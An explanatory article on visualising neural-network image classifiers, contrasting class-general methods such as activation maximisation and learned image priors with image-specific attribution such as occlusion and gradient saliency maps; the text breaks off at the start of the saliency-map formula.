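# Image-specific and class-general visualisation of image classifiers: which question each method answers

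## Two questions to ask of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks a label for it, such as "tabby cat" or "saxophone", from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network, its weights, until its answers mostly agree with the labels on a large collection of example pictures, so nobody writes rules for telling a cat from a dog. The resulting network can be accurate and still very hard to understand. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, has 60 million weights (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, 2015), and reading them would not tell anyone why a given picture got a given label.

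One way to study such a network is to make pictures from it. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, divide this work into two approaches. Some researchers look for an image that excites a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible, to learn what that part responds to. Others show how the network responded to one specific image. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the same calculus can produce both and researchers have used the same names for both.

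### From pixels to a class score

To a computer, an image is an array of numbers. A colour photograph has three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. The network that Zeiler and Fergus describe in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each, and sorts them into the 1000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

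The classifier is a convolutional network, which passes the array through a series of layers. The first layer slides 96 small filters across the picture. Each filter has a 7-by-7 grid of weights for each colour. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the sum is high where the picture resembles the filter. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged: relu(x) = max(x, 0). Next, max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, here 3 by 3 values, which shrinks the grid and makes the exact position of a match matter less. The second layer applies its own filters to the first layer's output, and so on. Zeiler and Fergus found responses to corners and edges in layer two, to dog faces and birds' legs in layer four, and to entire objects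 in layer five. The last layers discard the grid and combine everything into one number per category.

A *unit* is an element of the network that responds to an input with a number, called its *activation*. Units that apply the same filter at different positions form a *channel*, or feature map. Yosinski and colleagues show a layer with 256 channels, each a 13-by-13 grid. One of those channels responds to human and animal faces, although "face" is not among the 1000 categories. Units like these, between the picture and the final output, are called *hidden units*.

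A convolutional layer keeps the layout of the image, so a unit's position in the grid roughly shows where in the image its evidence lies. Position is a less reliable guide in transformers, a newer design that mixes information from the whole image in its early layers. According to *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), a transformer element's position may not match the location of the pixels that drive it.

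The number that the network computes for each category is the *class score*, or logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into *class probabilities*, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

P(dog) = exp(S_dog) / [exp(S_dog) + exp(S_cat) + …]

Suppose a network with only two categories, dog and cat, gives each a score of 4, so the probability of "dog" is 0.5. If changing a few pixels lowers the cat score to 2, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.88, although the dog score has not changed. A visualisation of the probability can therefore show evidence against the other categories as well as evidence for dogs. Zintgraf and colleagues observed this with a photograph of an elephant whose three top categories were all kinds of elephant. Their maps for the three scores looked alike, since much the same features are evidence for each kind, but their maps for the three probabilities differed,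 with the ears making the crucial difference.

The last basic concept is the gradient, of which there are two kinds here. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate, for each weight, how much the network's error would change if that weight changed slightly. These rates of change are the gradient with respect to the weights, and training uses them to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the same backward calculation can continue to the picture itself without changing the network. It then gives the *input gradient*, which is, for each pixel, how much a score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

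For a linear classifier, the input gradient gives both kinds of picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) begins with this case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S(I) = w·I + b. The input gradient is w for every photograph. The paper defines the class-general image as the one that maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖², where the second term penalises large pixel values. For the linear classifier, this image is w/(2λ), which is w rescaled. In a deep network, ReLU and max-pooling pass on some values and drop others depending on the input, so the gradient changes from one photograph to the next and no single picture can represent it for all of them.

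### One photograph, two questions

One of Zeiler and Fergus's test photographs shows a Pomeranian and a tennis ball, and their network labels it correctly. A person might ask two questions about the network's Pomeranian output. What does it respond to in general? Which pixels of this photograph raised it?

The first question can be answered without reference to a particular photograph. The answer is a *class-general visualisation*, usually a *preferred input*, which is an image, generated or found in a dataset, that makes the output respond strongly. It might show fur, a muzzle, or several muzzles at once. The result does not depend on whether the dog in the photograph being classified had a ball beside it.

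An *image-specific visualisation* answers the second question. It is usually an *attribution map*, which scores each pixel or region of the photograph by how much it contributed to the response. Zeiler and Fergus made one by sliding a grey square over the picture and recording the output at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped significantly, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". This is good evidence that the network relied on the face in this photograph, but it doesn't show how the network would label a Pomeranian photographed from behind. A preferred input might give some idea of that, but it could not show whether the ball affected the response to this photograph.

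### Three ways of drawing the line

Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds of picture in one short paper and distinguished them by whether the picture depends on a given image, rather than by what the viewer wants to learn. They write that their class picture "is not specific to any particular image", while their saliency map is image-specific. This difference can be tested by swapping the photograph while keeping the same network and seeing whether the visualisation changes.

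*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes feature visualisation from attribution by the question each answers. Feature visualisation generates examples to find out what a network, or some part of it, responds to. Attribution studies which part of an example is responsible for the network activating in a particular way. The object of study can be a single neuron, a channel or a whole layer, as well as a class score or class probability.

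Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) draw the distinction in a third way in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, using the words "interpretation" and "explanation". An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that a human can make sense of, such as pixels. An explanation is the collection of features that contributed to a decision for a given example.

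They also argue that these are separate tasks, not two ends of one scale. Suppose we search for an image typical of a class and add a penalty for differing from a particular photograph. As the penalty grows, the result moves closer to the photograph, and in the limit the search returns the photograph itself, which is useless. Making the general question more local therefore does not produce the specific one. We have to ask separately which features of this photograph make it representative of the class.

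The three formulations agree on ordinary cases but disagree about the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, which displays the size of the input gradient at each pixel. The map is image-specific, so it passes their own test. Montavon and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an explanation must account for the decision itself. They argue that the gradient shows what would make an image more or less a car, but doesn't answer the more basic question of what makes it a car. In their version of the gradient map, the pixel values add up to the squared length of the gradient rather than to the network's output. The difference is between *sensitivity*, how much the response would change if a pixel changed slightly, and *contribution*, the share of the response that a method assigns to the pixel. The stricter definition seems better for somebody who wants to know why a photograph got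 its label, although it rules out some maps that people commonly call explanations.

Zeiler and Fergus's method is a borderline case. They took the nine images that most strongly activated a channel and, for each, traced the activation back to the pixels behind it. Each of the nine resulting pictures is image-specific by Simonyan and colleagues' test, which applies to single pictures. Together, though, they show what the channel responds to in general, so the set comes close to feature visualisation as Olah and colleagues define it. For one channel, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common until the traced pictures showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

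### Scope and target

Discussions of visualisation often conflate two choices, scope and target. The *scope* is either any image or one particular image. The *target* is the class output or hidden unit whose response needs explaining. Early work covered all four combinations of scope and target. The fourth method in the table comes from *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009).

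| | Target: a class output | Target: a hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope: any image** | Simonyan and colleagues: an image generated to get a high class score | Erhan and colleagues: an input generated to give one hidden unit a high activation |
| **Scope: this image** | Simonyan and colleagues: a saliency map from the input gradient of the class score | Zeiler and Fergus: a backward projection from one hidden activation to the pixels of the image that caused it |

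Erhan and colleagues visualised networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. These networks were not classifiers, but the method also works on classifiers because it needs only the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the input.

The same photograph can produce different maps depending on the target. In Zeiler and Fergus's example of a car photograph, the strongest channel in layer five responded to the text on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Someone who used that channel's map to explain the label would have been wrong. Zintgraf and colleagues make the choice of target explicit by producing a separate map for each pair of an image and a unit, hidden or output.

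Yosinski and colleagues divide the field differently, into "dataset-centric" methods, which run data through the network, and "network-centric" ones, which need only the trained network. This third distinction is separate from scope, because a dataset-centric method can be either general or image-specific. Finding the dataset images that most excite a unit shows what the unit responds to in general, while Zeiler and Fergus's projection from a single image, also dataset-centric, concerns one picture.

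### Names that have shifted

The term "feature visualization" means different things in different papers. Olah and colleagues say in a note that it is one of many names that have been used for attribution. Zeiler and Fergus use it as the heading for their image-specific projections. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use it for the whole field, including covering parts of a photograph, tracing an activation back to pixels and generating an image from nothing.

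"Saliency map" has at least two established meanings. In research on human vision and parts of computer vision, it is a map of where people look first. In work on classifiers, it is an attribution map, which does not necessarily match where people look. Both meanings can matter in one study. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses "saliency maps" for the regions that contribute most to a prediction, and uses human gaze to validate explanations. Montavon and colleagues use "saliency" in a further sense, for the value of an input feature, and define the feature's relevance as its sensitivity multiplied by that value.

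The term "attribution" also covers methods that examine the training data instead of the input image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) distinguishes feature attribution, which scores parts of the input, from data attribution, which looks for the training examples that influenced a prediction.

Official standards have not settled the terminology. In a technical specification on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, and their own definitions differ from those of Montavon and colleagues. ISO/IEC define an explanation as the result of expressing a reason in a way people can understand, and an interpretation as the result of a person understanding it. Either may concern a single decision or a whole system.

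### Global and local explanation

Writers on explainable AI more broadly distinguish "global" from "local" explanations. A global explanation, in the ISO/IEC definition, describes how a model arrives at its predictions overall, and a local one describes how it arrived at a single prediction. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* draws this contrast between *where* a model looks in a single instance and *what* it encodes consistently across the dataset.

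Class-general and image-specific visualisation correspond roughly to global and local explanation. ISO/IEC expect a global explanation to give an overall understanding of how the model typically operates, but a preferred input for one unit gives much less than that. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) deals with this by dividing global explanations into those about the whole model and those about individual neurons. An attribution map for a hidden unit is local in scope, but it explains an activation inside the network rather than a prediction. Local explanations can also take forms other than maps, such as a justification of a single decision in words.

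The motivation for local explanations predates the deep classifiers above. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) criticised existing methods for ranking features across a whole dataset without explaining any single case. They proposed using the gradient of the class probability at the point in question. In one test, a classifier separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species by petal and sepal measurements. Petal size mattered most for both of the other species, but in opposite directions: *Iris setosa* differed from *versicolor* because its petals were smaller, and *Iris virginica* because its petals were larger. A global ranking would correctly put petal size near the top, but it would not show whether a particular flower's petals were too large or too small for *versicolor*.

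## What input does the network prefer?

The idea of a preferred input comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat a series of images while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and one cell fired strongly when a bar of light appeared at a certain position and angle. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes how researchers applied this approach to artificial networks. These are much easier to study than brains because anyone who has a network's weights can read the activation of every unit for any image and calculate the input gradient, which shows how to change the image to get a stronger response.

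### Dataset examples

The simplest method is to run many photographs through the network and keep those that activate a chosen unit most strongly, commonly the top nine. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) still uses this method. It takes the top 20 images for each neuron and uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to test whether one visual feature explains all of them.

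Dataset examples are real photographs, so they show inputs that the network could receive in practice. But it is hard to tell what in them the unit responds to. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, it might be responding to the bird or to the branch, and more pictures of birds on branches won't show which. Nguyen and colleagues add that the nine examples that activate a unit most may all show one kind of input, even when the unit also responds to others.

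In vision transformers, the part of an image that activates a feature can be tiny. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies features that a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, extracts from the transformer's activations. In early layers, these features were often active in only a few small patches of an image, sometimes just one. Showing the whole image was therefore uninformative, so the study displayed the patches that activated each feature most strongly.

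### Activation maximisation

Erhan and colleagues pointed out that there is no need to limit the search to existing images. A unit's activation h(x) is a function of the input image x, so one can look for the image that maximises it:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the overall size of the pixel values and ρ is a fixed number. Without the limit, doubling every pixel value would double the response of a first-layer unit. The best input for such a unit under the limit is a rescaled copy of its filter, as with the linear classifier.

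Deeper units have no such formula, so the search proceeds by gradient ascent. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixel values, calculated the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel, and moved every pixel a small step in the direction that raised the activation:

x_new = x + ε · ∂h(x)/∂x

The number ε sets the step size. After each step, the procedure rescaled the image to the average size of the images in the dataset. It ended when the activation had almost stopped rising. The network's weights stayed fixed throughout.

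They also checked whether each image was specific to its unit. When they tested the image generated for one unit on the others, it mostly activated only the unit it was made for. This check is useful because an image that activated every unit would reveal little about any one of them.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the class outputs of an ImageNet classifier. For a class c, they maximised S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where the penalty replaces the fixed size. They started with every pixel at zero, which represented the average training image because they had trained the network on mean-subtracted images. They added the mean image back at the end to get a picture. The results combined several views or parts of an object in a single image.

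### Choosing what to maximise

The same procedure works for any quantity with a gradient, including all the targets in *Feature Visualization*, which range from a single neuron or channel to a whole layer or a class output. For a layer, the search increases the squared activations. This exaggerates patterns that the layer already detects and produces the swirling "DeepDream" pictures. The procedure can also target two units at once. Nguyen and colleagues show an image for "castle" and "candle" together that looks like a castle on fire.

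To find the input a network prefers for a class, one can maximise either the class's score or its probability. Simonyan and colleagues chose the score because lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise the probability. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less clear.

There is another possible explanation for that result. The gradient of the probability P_c is

∂P_c/∂x = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_j P_j · ∂S_j/∂x)

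In a network with 1000 classes and equal scores, P_c is 0.001, so multiplying by it shrinks the gradient a thousandfold and the search barely moves. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this poor optimisation, rather than the influence of the other classes, may have spoiled the earlier pictures. They report good results using the logarithm of the probability, which removes the factor P_c. Olah and colleagues found no advantage in a similar trick, although they agree that probabilities can work well when a generative model keeps the images realistic.

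Maximising the class score also answers a different question from maximising the class probability. The hartebeest and the impala are both antelopes, so an image that raises the "hartebeest" score is likely to raise the "impala" score as well, possibly by more. Maximising the score therefore shows what counts as evidence for a hartebeest, but not necessarily what separates it from an impala. The probability, or its logarithm, is the better target for finding that difference.

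### Why the first results look like noise

Without a constraint on the image, gradient ascent on a deep classifier usually produces something no person would recognise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that looks like coloured static but is labelled "bell pepper" by their network. Such images consist largely of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness or colour changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

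The backward calculation causes part of the problem. Many networks skip positions as they slide a filter across the image, and max-pooling passes on only one value from each neighbourhood. As a result, some pixels receive much more gradient than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern, and repeated steps build this pattern into the image. Olah and colleagues consider this an important but incomplete explanation. Depth seems to make the problem worse. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies the technique to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, obtained clear pictures for early layers without special measures, and attributes this to the gradient having passed through few layers.

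The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that change a classifier's answer. If the search starts from a photograph of a school bus instead of random pixels, a slight change can be enough to make the classifier label it "ostrich". The noise shows that the network responds strongly to inputs very unlike photographs, but it doesn't help much in finding out what the network responds to in ordinary use. Researchers therefore add an *image prior*, a penalty or a learned model that keeps the generated image natural-looking.

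### Hand-made priors

One group of priors penalises high frequencies directly. The total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(I) = Σ |I(i+1, j) − I(i, j)| + |I(i, j+1) − I(i, j)|

The search then maximises the score minus a multiple of R. Yosinski and colleagues got a similar effect by blurring the image slightly at every step. Both methods also weaken genuine edges, which are sharp changes too. However, a penalty during the search does less damage than blurring the finished picture, because an edge can survive the penalty if it raises the score enough. Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, where the penalty made the eye more prominent in their images of a tench, a kind of fish.

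Another remedy is to move the image randomly before each step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5 per cent. A small shift leaves an eye or a wheel intact, but a noise pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid loses its effect, so the steps no longer reinforce it.

The Fourier parameterisation describes an image as a sum of regular wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that vary from pixel to pixel. Olah and colleagues adjusted the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, with a scaling that gives every frequency equal energy. Broad patterns have most of the energy in natural images, so the scaling makes the search move faster along them. The search can still reach any image, but the new variables change the direction of steepest ascent and therefore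 the peak it is likely to reach. Olah and colleagues could not tell for certain whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior.

These remedies improve small areas of the image more than its overall arrangement. A picture for "bell pepper" may contain several pieces of shiny green skin and no whole pepper. Addepalli and colleagues counted the animals in an image for "Madagascar cat" as the search went on, and found two after 100 steps, three after 200 and four after 500. The search raised the score both by making the features of individual cats clearer and by adding more cats, so a picture with four cats is poor evidence that the network responds specially to groups of cats. To get a single object, Addepalli and colleagues used larger steps for the pixels with the largest accumulated gradients, and then regrew the image outwards from its most active region.

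### Generator networks

A generator network is a learned prior. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) introduced this approach, which Nguyen and colleagues set out step by step in their survey. The first step is to train a network G that turns a code of 4096 numbers into an image resembling those in ImageNet. With G fixed, the search then changes the code h and not the pixels:

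h* = arg max a(G(h)) − R(h)

Here a is the activation of the unit under study, and R keeps the code within a reasonable range. Each step passes the code through the generator and the resulting image through the classifier, then backpropagates the gradient through both. Since a small change to the code alters many pixels together, the images have coherent shapes and natural colours.

A feature in the generated picture may come from the generator rather than the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on images with the colour channels swapped, as could happen through a programming error. The generated images came out in the swapped colours, although the generator had learned to reproduce ordinary ones. This is some evidence that the pictures can show a classifier's peculiarities, and it suggests that preferred inputs could reveal an error that accuracy figures or heatmaps might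 not. The test covers only colour, though, and a generator might reproduce unusual colours faithfully but still make an unusual shape look more normal.

### The prior as a probability

Montavon and colleagues put these methods into one framework. They treat the prior as a density p(x), which is high for images that resemble the data and low for images that don't, and search for the image that maximises

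log p(c | x) + log p(x)

The first term is the logarithm of the class probability. By Bayes' rule, p(x | c) = p(c | x) · p(x) / p(c), and p(c) is the same for every image, so the search finds the most likely image given the class, provided the classifier and the density are both accurate. The older penalties correspond to crude densities. For instance, −λ‖x‖² is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a bell-shaped density centred on a blank image, and an unconstrained search is equivalent to treating every image as equally likely.

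If the prior is too weak, the search can end at an image far from any data, which gets a high class probability but does not represent the class. If the prior fits some set of images too closely, the second term dominates and the result is a likely image from that set. That image would look convincing whatever the classifier had learned, and could hide the classifier's faults.

Montavon and colleagues conclude that the right prior depends on the purpose. For checking a classifier, they recommend erring towards a weak prior, such as one that only favours natural colours. When the classifier is already known to be right and the aim is to learn about the class, a prior that is too weak is a greater risk than one that is too strong. In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, they used a simple size penalty, a learned density and a generator. The classifier assigned all the images to the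 intended digit with full certainty, but only the learned density and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits, so the classifier's confidence does not show whether a prior is strong enough.

### Causes and correlates

The main argument for generating images is that it can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. Olah and colleagues make this claim when they compare generated images with dataset examples. Photographs show an object together with its usual surroundings, whereas a search that starts from noise adds a pattern only if the pattern raises the activation or the prior favours it.

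The best-known example comes from Google's 2015 blog post "Inceptionism", by Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka. They generated images for the class "dumbbell", and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached, probably because many training photographs showed somebody lifting the weight. Searching those photographs would also have revealed the arms, but not whether they affected the score. In the generated images, the arms appeared because the changes that drew them raised the "dumbbell" score, under a prior that mainly constrained neighbouring pixels to be similar.

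The example indicates that arm-like patterns count as evidence for "dumbbell". It does not show how much they count in a given photograph, or whether the network would correctly label a dumbbell on the floor. The argument also weakens as the prior gets stronger, since a generator trained on photographs might add arms to dumbbells by itself.

A follow-up test on real images can remove some of this doubt. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator to make images for which a captioning network would output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches but no birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. They also generated videos for a network that recognises activities, and the frames were unrelated to each other. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, the network gave much the same labels as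 before. In both cases the generated images suggested a hypothesis and an experiment with real data confirmed it, which seems the safest way to use them.

A drawback of generated images is that they can be far more extreme than anything in the data. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts human brain activity. Images optimised for a region that responds to faces produced about four times as much predicted activity there as a photograph of a face did. Bladon and Bent interpret such images as exaggerated stimuli, not typical faces. Although their model is not a classifier, the same caution applies to classifiers, because nothing makes a search for the maximum stop at a typical example. Dataset examples can also show what activates a unit moderately, whereas a standard search shows only the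 extreme.

### Facets and the diversity term

One picture may not be enough to describe a unit. A unit that detects dogs should respond to a close-up of a dog's face and to a side view of the whole animal. These different kinds of input are the unit's *facets*.

Erhan and colleagues searched for each unit's preferred input from nine random starting images. Most runs ended in roughly the same pattern, which suggested that each unit had one dominant preferred input. Their networks were small, but searches in later classifiers also tended to converge from different starting points. Dataset examples nevertheless showed that some of these later units, such as the face channel that Yosinski and colleagues found, had several facets, or distinct kinds of preferred input. Agreement between searches is therefore weak evidence that a unit has only one facet.

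Researchers have tried several ways to bring out the others. One is to sort the training images into clusters and start a search from the average image of each cluster. Olah and colleagues instead generate several images at once and add a *diversity term* that rewards differences between them. For each image they compute a Gram matrix G, whose entries record how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same positions:

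G(i, j) = Σ_(x,y) a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y)

The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix describes textures and combinations of features regardless of where they occur. The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity between two images' matrices, summed over all pairs of images. The search maximises this term together with the activation.

The diversity term can change what a person concludes about a unit. For one unit in GoogLeNet, which Olah and colleagues studied, a simple search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges curving the other way, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues thought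 such mixtures suggested that single neurons may not be the right elements to study.

Pushing the generated images to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and may divide a unit's inputs in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, the images showed several types of ball but did not clearly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. Clustering real images can divide the inputs more cleanly, but only those in the dataset.

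### Deeper networks and transformers

Most of these techniques were developed when classifiers were shallower. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Fourier method needed about a dozen random transformations to work on VGG, a classifier from 2014, and failed on modern networks regardless of the number. It also reports that images generated for a vision transformer had far more energy in fine, high-frequency patterns than ImageNet photographs did, a difference that did not appear with older networks.

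MACO prevents high-frequency noise from building up by fixing the amount of each frequency in advance. Each wave pattern in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. MACO sets all magnitudes to their average over natural photographs and lets the search change only the phases, which people mainly rely on to recognise objects. It needs no penalty term and only two transformations, random cropping and added noise.

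Fel and colleagues tested the images on six other classifiers. For images made from a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, these classifiers recognised the intended class in 82 to 97 per cent of cases with MACO and in 20 to 64 per cent with the Fourier method. On one vision transformer, removing the cropping, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas raised the average class score from 5.12 to 11.7 but made the images less similar to natural ones. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from natural frequencies to reveal a spurious feature, and that in earlier research dataset examples helped people more than generated images did.

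Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that MACO did much less well in their own tests. They generated images for ImageNet classes and recorded how often the network under study assigned its own image to the intended class:

| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.30% | 29.43% | 99.90% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.07% | 66.07% | 99.97% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.53% | 9.20% | 99.93% |
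| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | 25.30% | 44.33% | 99.80% |
| ViT-L-32 (transformer) | 17.03% | 24.87% | 89.60% |

An image optimised for a class can fail this test because raising one class score does not stop another from rising further. Görgün and colleagues also found that the older methods produced irrelevant features that misled the network. Their results may differ from the earlier MACO results partly because Fel and colleagues used different networks and larger images.

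VITAL generates images whose activations resemble those of real images, instead of maximising activation. To visualise a class, it records how strongly the channels in a few layers respond to randomly selected real photographs of that class, then adjusts the generated image until its activations have a similar distribution. This discourages repeated copies of an object, which would produce too many high activations. To visualise a hidden unit, it uses the image patches that activate the unit most strongly as the reference set. These patches may share a background, such as grass behind a bird's beak, so VITAL weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit.

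VITAL's images are easy to recognise. CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures and captions, identified 68 per cent of those for ViT-L-16, against 65 per cent of real ImageNet photographs. But Montavon and colleagues' warning about strong priors seems to apply here. The procedure for classes takes photographs of the class and makes the new image resemble them in the network's internal features, so a generated dog is recognisable partly because of the reference photographs. VITAL is therefore better suited to showing what a unit responds to in ordinary data than to discovering a strange input that no photograph contains.

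*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies one framework to both convolutional networks and vision transformers, including their intermediate layers. *DEXTER* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. It keeps this model fixed and learns a text prompt that makes the model generate images to excite the chosen neurons. The images are realistic, but Görgün and colleagues caution that such generators can introduce their own artefacts.

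Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to text prompts for another reason, which is that a prompt can carry only part of the information about what excites a feature. They also criticise both traditional methods. Activation maximisation finds an extreme point that may be unlike natural images, while a dataset search with a cutoff tends to collect examples that barely pass it, so a small change in the cutoff can replace many of them. They propose to describe a feature by a whole distribution of images,

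q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is again the density of natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly the activation counts. If s(x) is the logarithm of a class probability and β is 1, this is the same product that Montavon and colleagues maximise. The difference is that Zhou and colleagues draw many samples from the distribution instead of looking for its peak. Among all distributions with a given average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. In a test on two-dimensional toy data, it stayed closer to the original distribution than a cutoff with the same average activation did, and it changed less when the target level moved. For real images they draw the samples with a diffusion model guided by the feature's activation, and they applied the method to DINOv3, a recent vision model. This removes the text prompt but not the dependence on a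 learned prior, so a sample can still contain details that come from the diffusion model.

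## Which pixels in this image drove the response?

The dumbbell images Google generated could not show whether arms had affected the label of any particular photograph. That requires examining how the network responded to the photograph itself. The main argument for this approach is that its answers are easy to check. If a map marks a weightlifter's arms as the reason for the label, anyone can cover the arms and see whether the score falls. A preferred input is harder to check because it is not about any real image.

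Some methods change part of the image and record the effect on the output. Others work backwards through the network from a response to the pixels that drove it, which is much faster but involves more assumptions.

### Covering parts of the image

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs to find out whether the network was recognising the object or only using its surroundings. This test, called occlusion, measures how much the output changes when part of the image is hidden. The resulting map gives the probability of the correct class for each position of the square, so low values mark the important regions. Occlusion needs only the network's output, so it works on any classifier. In all three of their examples, the probability of the correct class dropped significantly when the square covered the object.

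They also recorded the activity of the hidden channel in layer five that responded most strongly to each uncovered photograph. For the Pomeranian, the channel and the label both depended on the dog's face. For the car, the channel depended on the text, while the label depended on the wheel. In the third photograph, which contained several objects, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the probability of the correct class was sensitive to the dog.

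Zeiler and Fergus explain the third case by noting that the classifier uses many channels. A channel can be very active and still have little effect on the label if the later layers give it little weight for that class. The pixels that activated the channel therefore did not necessarily drive the decision.

A weakness of occlusion is that the network also responds to the grey square. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that an altered image may look unnatural, so that the score drops simply because the network never saw anything like it in training. Zintgraf and colleagues reduce this problem by filling the hidden patch with content that could plausibly have been there. They take a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and use the surrounding pixels, within a 14-by-14 square, to draw ten replacements from a statistical model of image patches. They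 run the classifier on each altered image and average the ten class probabilities. The patch's score is its *weight of evidence*:

WE = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without the patch), where odds = p / (1 − p)

If the probability of the class is 0.8 with the patch and 0.5 without it, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 and the weight of evidence is 2. A negative value means the class becomes more probable when the patch is missing, so the patch was evidence against the class. Each pixel's final value is the average over all the patches that contain it.

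The sign of a pixel's effect can be informative. GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a cockatoo, and the map showed the bird's facial features as evidence for the label but parts of its body as evidence against it. Zintgraf and colleagues think the network probably treated the body as evidence for its second choice, a white wolf. A plain gradient map would not have distinguished evidence for the label from evidence against it because it displays only the size of each pixel's effect.

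The choice of replacement also affects the map. When Zintgraf and colleagues took replacements from the same position in other photographs, the map for a saxophone gave too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. Replacements that fitted the surroundings produced maps more concentrated on the object. They also slightly changed the map's meaning, since a patch then scores high only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings.

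The method is slow, taking on average 20 minutes per image with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG. The map also depends on the patch size. Removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, but the signs in the resulting map were hard to interpret, while very large patches made the map blurry.

Covering one region at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two visible wheels is enough for the label "car", covering one may leave the score almost unchanged, even though the classifier needs at least one of them. A mask that can take any shape solves some of these cases. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a method that searches for the smallest area whose removal lowers the class score, and blurs that area instead of painting it grey. In their view, all such tests can show that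 a classifier relies on an unexpected region, but not which layers or filters caused this.

### The gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues get a map from a single backward pass. They wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph I₀ by their influence on a class score S_c. In a linear classifier, the size of each weight gives this ranking. A deep network's score is not linear, but close to I₀ a linear function can approximate it. The first-order Taylor expansion is

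S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

Collecting the constant terms gives w · I + b, which has the same form as a linear classifier, except that w, the input gradient, is specific to one photograph. In a network built from filters, ReLUs and max-pooling, the approximation is exact as long as no ReLU turns on or off and no maximum moves to another position. It can be badly wrong for larger changes, such as removing the whole dog.

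A colour photograph has three gradient values at each pixel. The map keeps the largest of them, ignoring the sign:

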